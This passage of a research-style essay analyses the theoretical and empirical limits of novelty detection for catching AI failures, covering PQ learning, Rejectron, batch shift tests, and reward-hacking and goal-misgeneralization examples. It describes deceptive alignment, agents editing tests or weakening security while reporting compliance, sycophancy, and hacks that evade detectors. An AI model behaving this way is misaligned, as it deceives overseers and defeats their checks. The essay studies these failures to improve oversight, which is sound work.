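The detector works at 1% contamination but is nearly useless at 5%. Real data may be as contaminated as the last row of the table, judging by SWE-agent-LM-32B's fine-tuning data, which includes flawed attempts that passed their tests.

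A better method might reveal that the trusted cases fall into two groups. Someone would then have to work out which group uses the bad mechanism, which requires information the detector does not have.

### When the bad mechanism is the normal one

Contamination can reach 100% even when the trusted data contains no bad outcomes. In CoinRun, every training level in which the agent got the coin would count as trusted, although the agent was only running to the right. When the coin was later moved, the agent probably ran past it using much the same computation. If so, a detector that looks for unusual computation would not flag the failure.

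ARC hopes that its approach can catch a more worrying case, deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal. In its example, a model that wants as many paperclips as possible predicts videos accurately during training because it has concluded that it must do so to survive. After deployment, it gives wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. In training, its answers vary only with its beliefs about the videos, since it always decides to be honest. After deployment, they also vary with its strategy, and a detector might notice the difference. The developers could then shut the model down and retrain it on the flagged case. ARC concedes that this may not be enough if even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can judge the flagged case.

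Whether the deceptive model counts as having a new reason depends on how finely the detector describes reasons. The model was honest in training and dishonest later for the same purpose, to get more paperclips, so a detector that describes reasons by their purpose would accept both. Flagging every new calculation would catch the betrayal, but it would also stop a trustworthy model each time it worked out what to do in a new situation. Vaniver, commenting on the AI Alignment Forum copy (paulfchristiano, 2022), suggested that the typical important case looks more like "wanting to do things for unusual reasons". To catch that, a detector would have to distinguish a new goal from a new way of pursuing an old one.

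## Guarantees from declining unfamiliar inputs

None of the detectors described so far has a guaranteed limit on how many failures it will miss, and Zhang and colleagues proved that no useful limit is possible without assumptions about the new data. Work in learning theory avoids this problem by letting the learner see the new inputs, without their correct labels, before it decides which ones to answer. This work provides the strongest theoretical case for declining unfamiliar inputs.

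### PQ learning

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) introduced a setting called PQ learning, where P is the distribution of the training data and Q the distribution of the test data. The learner receives n correctly labeled training inputs from P and n unlabeled test inputs from Q, which can be any distribution. In one version, an adversary who knows the trained classifier can replace any number of test inputs with inputs of its choice.

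The learner outputs a classifier and a rule for which inputs to refuse. With high probability, two shares must both be small:

- **Errors:** the share of test inputs that the learner accepts and gets wrong.
- **Needless refusals:** the false-alarm rate on new inputs from P.

The guarantee limits refusals only on normal data, because a learner may have to refuse everything if the test data have nothing in common with the training data. The refusal rate on the test distribution Q exceeds the rate on the training distribution P by at most the total variation distance between them.

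Both shares shrink roughly as √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension of the model class, the set of rules the learner can choose from. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "yes between a and b, no elsewhere", d is 2, because such rules can produce all four labellings of two points but can't answer yes to the outer two of three points and no to the middle one.

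With d = 2 and 10,000 examples of each kind, Goldwasser and colleagues' formula limits both shares to 7.6% with 95% confidence. With a million of each, the limit falls to 0.9%. When training and test data come from the same distribution, the error shrinks faster, roughly as d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes when the distributions differ.

The learner needs the test inputs because an adversary can find a single error and repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight handwritten lower-case letters. They took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies, changing one pixel slightly in each. SelectiveNet, a network that learns from training data alone when to abstain, had a reported error rate of 77% on this test, compared with 0.8% on a mix of lower-case and capital letters. Each copy looked like an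 ordinary letter, but 3,000 near-identical images in one test set are suspicious. A simple method that learned to tell test images from training images, and refused those that were clearly test images, had low error and few needless refusals on both tests.

### Rejectron on ten parcels

Rejectron, an algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues, looks for other rules that fit the training data equally well but give different answers on many test inputs. Suppose a robot's arm shakes at certain loads, so it drops parcels within some unknown range of weights and carries all others. In training it carried ten parcels, weighing 6, 7, 8 and so on up to 15 kg. The ten new parcels weigh 7.4, 8.6, 9.5, 10.3, 10.4, 10.5, 10.6, 12.2, 20 and 22 kg. The error limit is 15%.

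1. Choose a rule that fits the training data. "The robot never drops anything" fits all ten parcels.
2. Find the rival rule that disagrees with this one on as many new parcels as possible. Each disagreement on a training parcel carries a penalty so large that the rival must fit the training data too. The best rival is "the robot drops parcels between 10.1 and 10.9 kg", which disagrees on four of the ten.
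3. Four in ten is above the limit, so refuse all parcels between 10.1 and 10.9 kg.
4. Repeat. The best remaining rival is "the robot drops parcels between 15.1 and 25 kg", which disagrees on two of the ten. Refuse those weights as well.
5. Stop when no rival disagrees on more than 15% of the new parcels. Every remaining rival disagrees on at most one.

The robot carries four parcels and asks for help with six. It will drop at most one of the four. The true rule also fits the training data, so it would have been chosen as a rival if it disagreed with the robot's rule on more than one of them.

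A detector that measured distance from the average weight would flag the parcels of 20 and 22 kg but not the four near 10.5 kg, which is the average of the training weights. Rejectron refuses these four because they cluster in a gap between training examples. It would also refuse most of the errors that a search finds in the simpler network from Gilmer and colleagues' sphere experiment, if those errors filled the test set, because a rule with the correct weights fits all the training points and disagrees with the network on those errors.

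The limit on errors holds for any amount of training data, but having less data leads to more needless refusals. Ten training parcels divide the scale into eleven gaps, and an ordinary new parcel is equally likely, on average, to land in any of them. Refusing two gaps therefore means refusing up to about 18% of ordinary parcels. With 1,000 training parcels, two gaps would contain about 0.2%.

### Assumptions and human ratings

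The guarantee depends on the following assumptions:

- The true rule belongs to the model class and is the same for training and test data.
- The class is simple enough for d to be much smaller than n.
- Unlabelled test data are available.
- The learner can find the rule in the class that best fits any set of labels.

A reward model's labels are people's choices between two answers, and these choices may not follow a fixed rule. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged some pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When the original preference was slight, they repeated it in 17 of 29. If each judgement departs from a person's settled preference with the same probability, 68% agreement implies that this probability is 20%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

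Excluding a few careless raters would probably not solve this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency varied continuously across raters of harmful content, with no separate group of bad raters. *Omni-Reward* (2025) used PhD students with explicit written criteria, but still discarded 15% of its samples because the raters could not agree.

The damage depends on whether the inconsistency is random. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a version of Rejectron still works if each label is wrong with probability below one half, but the number of extra training examples it needs grows with the square of n. If the wrong labels can fall anywhere, no learner can guarantee that errors and needless refusals are both below √(η/8), where η is the error rate of the best rule in the class. For η = 20%, this bound is about 16%.

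Systematic mistakes are worse because they don't violate the assumptions. If most raters prefer the answer that flatters the user, a rule that rewards flattery can fit the labels perfectly. The guarantee then limits how often the learner departs from the raters' preferences, so the learner can accept flattering answers and score them highly without violating it.

Reward models also violate the simplicity assumption. The VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least as large as its number of weights. With d at one million, which is tiny for a language model, the formula requires about 29 billion labelled examples to limit both shares to 5%. Real networks often generalize much better than such formulas suggest, but the evidence for their reliability then comes from tests, not the theorem.

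Developers can satisfy the third assumption during reinforcement learning, because they can collect as many of the policy's answers as they like, but they would have to repeat the procedure as the policy changes. The assumption is harder to satisfy in deployment, because requests arrive one at a time.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*. An adversary inserts any number of inputs into a stream of normal ones, and the learner must answer or abstain on each input as it arrives. Mistakes always count against the learner, but abstentions count only on normal inputs. A learner that knows the normal distribution can limit its expected needless abstentions to two over the whole stream. For d = 2, it then makes at most 64 mistakes in 10,000 rounds and 96 in a million. If the learner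 doesn't know the normal distribution and the adversary fixes its inputs in advance, mistakes and needless abstentions both grow as √(dT) over T rounds at the best balance between them. Knowing the normal distribution therefore helps a lot, but the learner still needs the correct label after each answer. An agent with a flawed reward would receive wrong labels in the cases that matter most.

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives a method that assigns a loss to each abstention and chooses which test inputs to refuse by minimizing the worst possible total loss over all rules that fit the training data. The expected loss is at most the abstention loss times the total variation distance between P and Q, plus a term of order d/n. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1, an abstention has a loss of 0.1 and the distance is 10%, the first term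 is 0.01. For d = 2 and n = 10,000, the second is 0.006. The bound is about as good as if the learner knew both distributions, but it assumes, like Rejectron, that the true rule is in the class.

### How training errors return

Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption that some rule fits the data perfectly. Their algorithm first trains a classifier and then filters the test data:

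1. Separate the inputs by the classifier's answer.
2. Search for a simple function of the features (a low-degree polynomial) whose average over the accepted test inputs with a given answer is much larger than its average over the matching training inputs.
3. Find a threshold above which such inputs are at least R times as common in the test data as in the training data, and refuse everything above it.
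4. Repeat until the search finds nothing.

Each round removes a share of the test data at least R times the share of normal data it removes, so the filter refuses at most about 1/R of normal inputs in total. A larger R means fewer needless refusals, but it lets the accepted test data over-represent some normal cases by a larger factor, including cases the classifier gets wrong.

The bound on errors makes this cost explicit. Let t be the classifier's error rate on the training data. Take the rule in the class with the lowest combined error on training and test data, and let a be its error rate on the training data and b its error rate on the test data. The share of test inputs that the learner accepts and gets wrong is then at most

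b + R(a + t) + ε

where ε is a small term that shrinks with more data. Suppose that a, b and t are all 0.5%, and leave out ε.

| R | Normal inputs refused, at most | Test inputs accepted and wrong, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 5% | 20.5% |
| 100 | 1% | No guarantee |

A classifier that is right on 99.5% of its training data can therefore lose its guarantee entirely if its users tolerate only 1% needless refusals. An optimizer could exploit this by making the classifier's training errors more common. A tenfold increase would take them from 0.5% to 5% of the inputs, and a filter with R = 10 need not refuse any of them. Best-of-n amplifies any option at most n-fold, so it need not trigger a filter whose R is n or more. Limiting needless refusals to 1% requires an R of about 100, and a filter with that R need not catch best-of-100.

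A better algorithm could not remove this problem completely. Goldwasser and colleagues gave simple examples in which every learner has either errors or needless refusals on the order of the square root of a, which is about 7% when a = 0.5%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also assume a well-behaved training distribution, such as a normal distribution, and rules that simple polynomials can approximate closely from above and below. Neither assumption is known to hold for text and large neural networks.

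### Stopping partway through a task

An agent makes many decisions in a row, and one mistake can lead it into situations that its training did not cover. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to agents that imitate an expert. The learner sees the situations the expert encountered and the actions it took in a training environment, but only the situations in the new environment. The paper's example is a self-driving car that learns from a fleet with full sensors and then from another city's public dashcam footage, which doesn't record the steering.

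The agent must rarely stop in the training environment, and before it stops in the new one, it must do almost as well as the expert. The algorithm, SeqRejectron, works as follows:

1. Keep every policy in the class that matches all the demonstrations.
2. Choose any one of them as the base policy.
3. Use the recordings to choose a small set of the other policies as validators.
4. Follow the base policy as long as all the validators agree with it, and stop at the first disagreement.

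A small set is enough by symmetry. If 20 policies are drawn at random from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the base policy, so a particular one disagrees before all the others at most one time in 20. The other 19 therefore give a warning in time on at least 95% of the recorded runs. Goel and colleagues show that some way of drawing validators achieves this against every policy that fits the demonstrations, including the expert's own, which the learner cannot identify.

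The number of validators does not depend on the length of the task. Applying Rejectron separately to each step would require about 10,000 times as many examples for a task of 100 steps, because the requirement grows with the square of the length. With SeqRejectron, both the stopping rate and the extra cost shrink as √(log |Π|/n), where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and the costs are scaled to the largest possible total. Policies that choose actions at random need more data. For them, the agent adds up the Hellinger distances between its action probabilities and each validator's, and stops when any sum exceeds a limit.

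In CoinRun, "run to the right" and "get the coin" would both match every demonstration in which the coin is at the end of the level. With "get the coin" as a validator, the agent would stop at a coin in the middle of the level, where the two policies diverge. Trinh and colleagues' agent rarely asked for help there. The method could do better because it uses recordings from the changed levels and compares whole policies. But the policy class must contain a policy that can perceive the coin, which Trinh and colleagues' agent perhaps could not do.

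Goel and colleagues also consider handing control to the expert when the agent stops. They prove that the two together then do nearly as well on the whole task as the expert would have alone, so the agent seldom leaves the expert in a situation the expert can't recover from. All these guarantees are relative to the expert, who may be wrong. They also apply only to a policy that still matches the demonstrations, which excludes a coding agent that has learned through reinforcement learning to edit tests.

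### Judging a whole batch

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned Rejectron into a practical test called the Detectron. They note that Rejectron handles only yes-or-no questions, needs a data set whose size grows with the square of the number of training examples, and has no protection against overfitting. The Detectron tests whether a batch of new inputs comes from a distribution on which the deployed classifier may no longer be reliable, rather than deciding which inputs to refuse.

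The test trains up to five new classifiers to match the old one on the training data and disagree with it on the new batch. It repeats this with many batches of normal data. If disagreeing is easier on the new batch than on 95% of the normal ones, the test reports a harmful shift.

The researchers tested this on new photographs collected in nearly the same way as CIFAR-10, on tissue slides from other hospitals, and on heart patients from other health systems. All three shifts reduced the accuracy of the original classifiers. The table shows how often each test detected the shift at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The Detectron results are for the version that measures how uncertain the combined classifiers are.

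| Shift | Detectron, 10 inputs | Detectron, 20 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs | Mahalanobis distance, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs | 35% | 56% | 92% | 4% |
| Other hospitals | 97% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Heart patients | 45% | 88% | 100% | 66% |

On the photographs, a test based on a version of the Mahalanobis distance did no better than guessing, even with 50 inputs. The new images looked like the old ones in the features it used.

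A batch shows how firmly the training data determine a set of answers. A flexible network can change its answer on almost any single input and still match the training data, so one disagreement means little. Changing the answers on 40 of 50 inputs is much harder, unless the training data barely constrain the classifier on those inputs. A batch also shows repetition, as with the copied letters.

When the researchers trained the test's new classifiers for too long, the classifiers learned to disagree on everything, including normal data. The test can also miss harmful shifts when the training data don't constrain the model class enough. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), a corrected training objective improved detection on the heart data at every batch size tested. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a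 related monitor that should ignore shifts that don't worsen the model's performance.

A batch test can detect only changes in the data in the batch. If a coding agent starts editing tests while the mix of requests stays the same, a batch test on the requests has no change to detect. A batch test on the agent's answers could detect one, but the classifier being tested would then be the reward model, and the result would show only whether the reward model's scores still follow from the human ratings.

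In theory, judging batches and judging single inputs are equally hard. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that any efficient method for rejecting whole test sets can be turned into one that rejects individual inputs. Suppose a method accepts a batch of training inputs and rejects a batch of test inputs. If we replace the training inputs with test inputs one at a time, the verdict must change at some point, so the method can tell the two kinds of input apart slightly better than chance from a single example. Combining many such weak tests on different regions of the data gives a strong one.

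Because the two tasks are equivalent, hardness results for one also apply to the other. Without assumptions about the training distribution, both are at least as hard as a learning problem that researchers have failed to solve efficiently for decades, even for rules with a flat boundary. Klivans and colleagues found an efficient method for flat boundaries when the learner can request the correct labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test data.

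## What share of failures novelty detection could catch

A detector may catch nearly every failure of one kind and almost none of another. The share it catches therefore depends on which failures are counted, how many false alarms people will tolerate and which reference data it uses.

### Which failures, and at what cost

*Terminal Wrench* (2026) is a collection of 3,632 runs in which AI agents exploited flaws in 331 software environments. One category, "hollow implementation", appears in 2,243 of the runs. A detector that caught only those would catch 62% of the runs but only one of at least nine kinds of exploit. Weighting the runs by harm would give a third measure. In 80 runs, the agent weakened security while reporting that it had complied, and one such run could do more damage than many hollow implementations. The researchers deliberately elicited these exploits, so the counts do not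 show how often each kind occurs in normal use.

The false-alarm rate also needs a unit, such as per step or per task. If a detector flags 1% of an agent's normal steps, independently of one another, it will interrupt about 63% of normal 100-step tasks. To interrupt only 1% of them, it can flag at most about one normal step in 10,000.

However failures are counted, a novelty detector is useful only if it catches a larger share of them than its false-alarm rate, which is the share it would catch if novelty had nothing to do with error. The maximum share depends on the information the detector has. It is highest for a detector with perfect information about what normal cases and failures look like, and lower for one that uses only the model's own features. Tested detectors often fall below both limits.

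### Perfect knowledge of both distributions

Suppose that a coding agent's runs fall into three types, with these invented frequencies.

| What the agent edits | Normal runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Only the function | 90% | 20% |
| Only the test | 3% | 60% |
| Both | 7% | 20% |

A detector that flags runs in which the agent edits only the test catches 60% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 3%. If it also flags runs with both edits, it catches 80% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The catch rate is then 70 points higher than the false-alarm rate, and no other choice of which types of run to flag gives a larger gap.

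This largest gap is the total variation distance (TV) between normal cases and failures. It is defined as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The proof that it limits every detector is short:

1. A detector flags some set of cases, A.
2. Its catch rate is the probability of A among failures, and its false-alarm rate is the probability of A among normal cases.
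3. The difference between these two probabilities can't exceed the largest such difference over all sets, which is the TV.

So the catch rate is at most the false-alarm rate plus the total variation distance. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) gives the same inequality for detectors that flag cases with some probability instead of always or never.

Detectors cannot always reach the bound. In the example, the bound is a catch rate of 73% at a false-alarm rate of 3%, but the best detector catches 60%. The gap can be much larger at low false-alarm rates. Best-of-64 sampling multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most 64, so a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can catch at most about 6% of the winners. The bound at that rate is 92%, because the winners have a TV of 92% from the reference distribution.

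The TV also limits the AUROC, which can be at most ½ + TV − TV²/2 according to *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), or 0.955 for a TV of 70%. The paper constructs a case where a pure novelty score, based only on how improbable a text is for human writers, reaches this limit. In that case, a share of the AI text equal to the TV is text that no human would write. Novelty detection therefore does as well as any detector could when the failures that differ from normal cases lie outside the support of the normal cases.

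Now suppose the agent cheats by writing the expected answers into the function. Its failures might then be 88% function edits, 4% test edits and 8% edits to both. The TV falls to 2%, so a detector with a false-alarm rate of 3% can catch at most 5% of failures. A detector that reads the code inside the function could catch more, because the TV depends on how much detail the detector's input includes.

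*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that judging cases in batches also raises the limit on detection. If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of single cases from two sources is 10%, the best possible AUROC for judging one case at a time is 0.595. For batches of 1,000 independent cases, the TV is at least 98.7%, but a verdict on a batch doesn't identify the individual failures in it.

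Limiting KL divergence during training also limits the total variation distance (TV). *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the TV by √(KL/2). If the KL divergence between the new policy and the original is 0.02 nats, the TV is at most 10%, so a detector that flags 1% of the original's outputs flags at most 11% of the new policy's. The new policy's failures may still be easy to detect, because they can be a small and unusual part of its outputs.

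### What the model's own features allow

A detector that works from a model's features can't do better than the best detector that sees the full input, since the second detector could compute the features itself. The feature-based detector can do much worse if the model gives normal cases and failures the same features. Li and colleagues estimated this ceiling for images with their oracle, which had examples of both kinds of data.

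Real detectors learn only from familiar data, which lowers their results further. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) compared such detectors with a simple classifier that had labelled examples of the novel class, in 19 settings with text, documents and images. The features recorded how a network's internal representation shifted when parts of the network were switched off. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector matched it. In the hardest case, newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the classifier scored 0.88 and the detectors 0.51 to 0.60. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, but the gap is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that the useful features differ from one kind of novelty to the next.

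Theory does not rule out successful novelty detection, but it offers no general guarantee. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, no method can learn out-of-distribution detection from familiar data alone. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that error-free detection is impossible in general when the familiar and novel distributions overlap. It also suggests that detection may be more feasible in practice, where the data may be easier to separate than in the worst case.

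### What tested detectors achieve

Nobody appears to have published what share of reward hacking or goal misgeneralization a novelty detector catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. The closest results use other measures, which are easy to misread.

Pan and colleagues reported the AUROC of their detectors and the F1 score, which combines the share of problematic policies caught with the share of flags that are correct. All three detectors had an F1 of 0.824 on the traffic task with wrong weights, the same score they would get by flagging every policy. Seven of the ten policies in that task were problematic, so flagging all ten would catch every problem with 70% of flags correct.

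Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested whether language models can spot hacks in 517 coding conversations, 249 of them harmless. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, and software engineers checked them. The best detector, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% when it judged conversations one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. This rate is the average of the F1 scores for hacked and harmless conversations. Calling every conversation harmless would score about 33%, and a detector with no false alarms would need to catch only about 12% of the hacks to score 45%.

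The models were also better at naming the type of hack when most conversations in the group were harmless. This supports comparing conversations with normal cases, as novelty detection does, but suggests that the comparison gets harder as hacks become common. The models correctly named mechanical hacks, such as test changes, much more often than hacks that depended on context or style.

CoinRun is the one failure for which there is evidence about all three ceilings, thanks to Trinh and colleagues.

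| What the detector uses | Coins in unusual places that it could catch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the training and test levels | All of them, with no false alarms | In training, the coin was always beside the right-hand wall |
| The agent's own features | Perhaps no more than chance | A helper trained on these features asked for help less often when a coin was visible |
| Familiar data only | Not measured | Requests led to no more reward than random ones |

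The middle row is the least certain, because the researchers trained the helper to get a high reward rather than to find coins. Even perfect detection would stop the agent more often than necessary, since many of the moved coins lie on its path anyway.

### Goal misgeneralization: everything is rare in some respect

Distinguishing situations are easy to flag if they are as rare in training as Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume and the detector knows which feature identifies them. They are harder to flag if the detector doesn't know the feature. Suppose a maze has 100 independent features, such as the position of the cheese, the colour of the walls and the number of dead ends, and each has an unusual value in 1% of training mazes. Only the position of the cheese separates the true goal from the proxy, but the detector doesn't know this. A normal maze has one unusual value on average, and a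 maze with the cheese out of place has about two.

The natural score for a maze is its number of unusual values. If every feature is equally likely to be the one that matters, the Neyman–Pearson theorem implies that no other score catches more failures on average. This is because the score is proportional to the maze's probability when one randomly chosen feature is forced to be unusual, divided by its normal probability. In the table, the detector breaks ties at random to get a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%.

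| Features that might matter | Normal mazes with at least one unusual value | Distinguishing mazes caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 14% |
| 100 | 63% | 4% |
| 1,000 | Practically all | 2% |

With 100 features, the detector can therefore either flag every unusual value and stop the agent in 63% of normal mazes, or keep false alarms rare and miss 96% of the mazes that matter. More training data would not help, because the detector already has the exact frequency of each value. It lacks information about which rare values affect the goal.

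Real surroundings rarely change in only one respect, and novelty detection works better when the change is large. With the same 100 features and a 1% false-alarm rate, a maze with five unusual features would always be flagged. A beach would be easy to flag as novel for a robot trained in warehouses. Features are also correlated in practice, so 100 features may behave like far fewer. But moving the coin changed little else in the level, and nothing pushes an optimizer to change more features than its proxy requires.

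A designer who knows that the relevant feature is among ten candidates can also watch only those and catch 14% instead of 4%. Doing much better requires a way to find out which features separate possible goals, such as comparing policies that all fit the demonstrations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' adversary can do this during training, but only if levels that distinguish those goals are available then. When they aren't, the researchers suggest asking for help instead, so the detector is most needed when its designer knows least about what to look for.

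### Reward hacking depends on the reference

For reward hacking, the maximum catch rate depends mainly on how common the hack is in the reference data. Suppose that hacks make up a share ε of those data and that new hacks look like the ones already there. The detector treats all the reference data as normal, so its builder chooses a threshold that flags a share f of them. Even if every flagged example were a hack, the detector would catch at most a share f/ε of the hacks.

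| Hack | Reference data | Share of the reference that is hacks | Highest catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a user's false belief | The original model's answers | 20% | 5% |
| Exploiting a flawed test | The original model's attempts | 0.1% | 100% |
| Exploiting a flawed test | Recent attempts, after the hack has taken over | 50% | 2% |

When the reward is wrong on common cases, as in the first row, even perfect knowledge of the hack hardly helps novelty detection. It could catch more if training favoured an unusual form of the hack, such as flattery far more effusive than anything the original model wrote. But Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, say the most common kind exploits surface features such as length and agreement. If they are right, the hacks that novelty detection is worst at catching account for a large share of incidents.

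The second row is the best case for novelty detection, but the problem of unknown features applies here too. Honest solutions also contain things the original model wrote only once in 1,000 attempts, so the detector has to distinguish the rare things that indicate cheating from those that don't.

The third row has the same exploit but a different reference. An experiment by Balachandran illustrates how much the reference matters, although it involved document types instead of reward hacks. A network had been trained to classify documents, including memos, and the detector's reference data also contained memos. When the test treated memos as novel, the detector's AUROC was 0.326, worse than guessing, although a classifier with labels could identify the memos perfectly. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

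Retraining changed the network as well as the reference data, so Balachandran repeated the test on image classifiers and changed only the reference data. In 18 of 20 cases where the reference data included the supposedly novel class, the best detector scored below 0.65 while a classifier given labels separated the class almost perfectly. This combination never occurred when the same classes were absent from the reference data.

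The ceiling for an exploit that first appears in an untested setting can fall anywhere between these extremes, depending on how many similar tricks the reference contains.

These ceilings all assume that the distribution of failures stays fixed. Pan and colleagues suggest including the detector in the training objective to remove unwanted behaviour, but warn that training would then optimize the policy against the detector. The surviving hacks would be those that look normal, so the TV between hacks and honest work would shrink during training.

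### A tally of published examples

Published catalogues give another, rougher view of the question. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title term for behaviour that meets the literal objective without achieving the intended result, a category that largely overlaps with reward hacking. Krakovna also maintains a public list of cases, and a copy of it, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, each with a short description.

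The tally below covers all 62 entries. An entry goes in the first row if its description mentions a bug, a crash or a quirk of the game, simulator or machine, or an effect that should have been impossible. It goes in the second row if the system exploited an error made by a learned model or a human judge. The rest go in the third row.

| Source of the exploit | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A malfunction or impossible effect | 21 (34%) | A program for landing aircraft caused an overflow in the simulator, which then treated huge forces as zero |
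| A learned model or human judge | 8 (13%) | An agent playing *Pong* fooled a learned reward by bouncing the ball back and forth |
| Neither | 33 (53%) | A robot vacuum cleaner with a penalty for hitting its bumpers drove backwards, because it had no bumpers at the back |

A detector that compares each state with those reached in honest attempts has a good chance of flagging the malfunctions. Two of the eight cases in the second row also fit the standard argument well. In one, a robot arm moved in a peculiar way that was absent from the training data of the classifier judging its success. In the other, planners chose routes through the parts of the environment that their learned model predicted least accurately.

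Most of the remaining 33 cases used abilities that the designers had given the system. In a football simulation, for example, the player kicked the ball out of play so that the goalkeeper had to throw it in, which left a clear shot at goal. A single kick out of play is ordinary, so only a comparison of whole games would show that the player did it too often. The rows do not separate the cases cleanly, however. The third row includes a program that deleted the file of expected answers, which a detector could easily flag. The first row includes three doubtful cases, such as a key in *Montezuma's Revenge* that reappeared because of what may have been an intended feature.

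The tally shows how such cases differ, not how often each kind occurs. People submit examples because they find them surprising, which favours spectacular malfunctions. Many entries come from evolutionary algorithms and video games, and each counts once however often it happened. Sycophancy and padded answers do not appear. The tally also leaves out goal misgeneralization, which has a separate list. The 34% in the first row is therefore probably higher than the share of malfunctions among language models' reward hacks in ordinary use.
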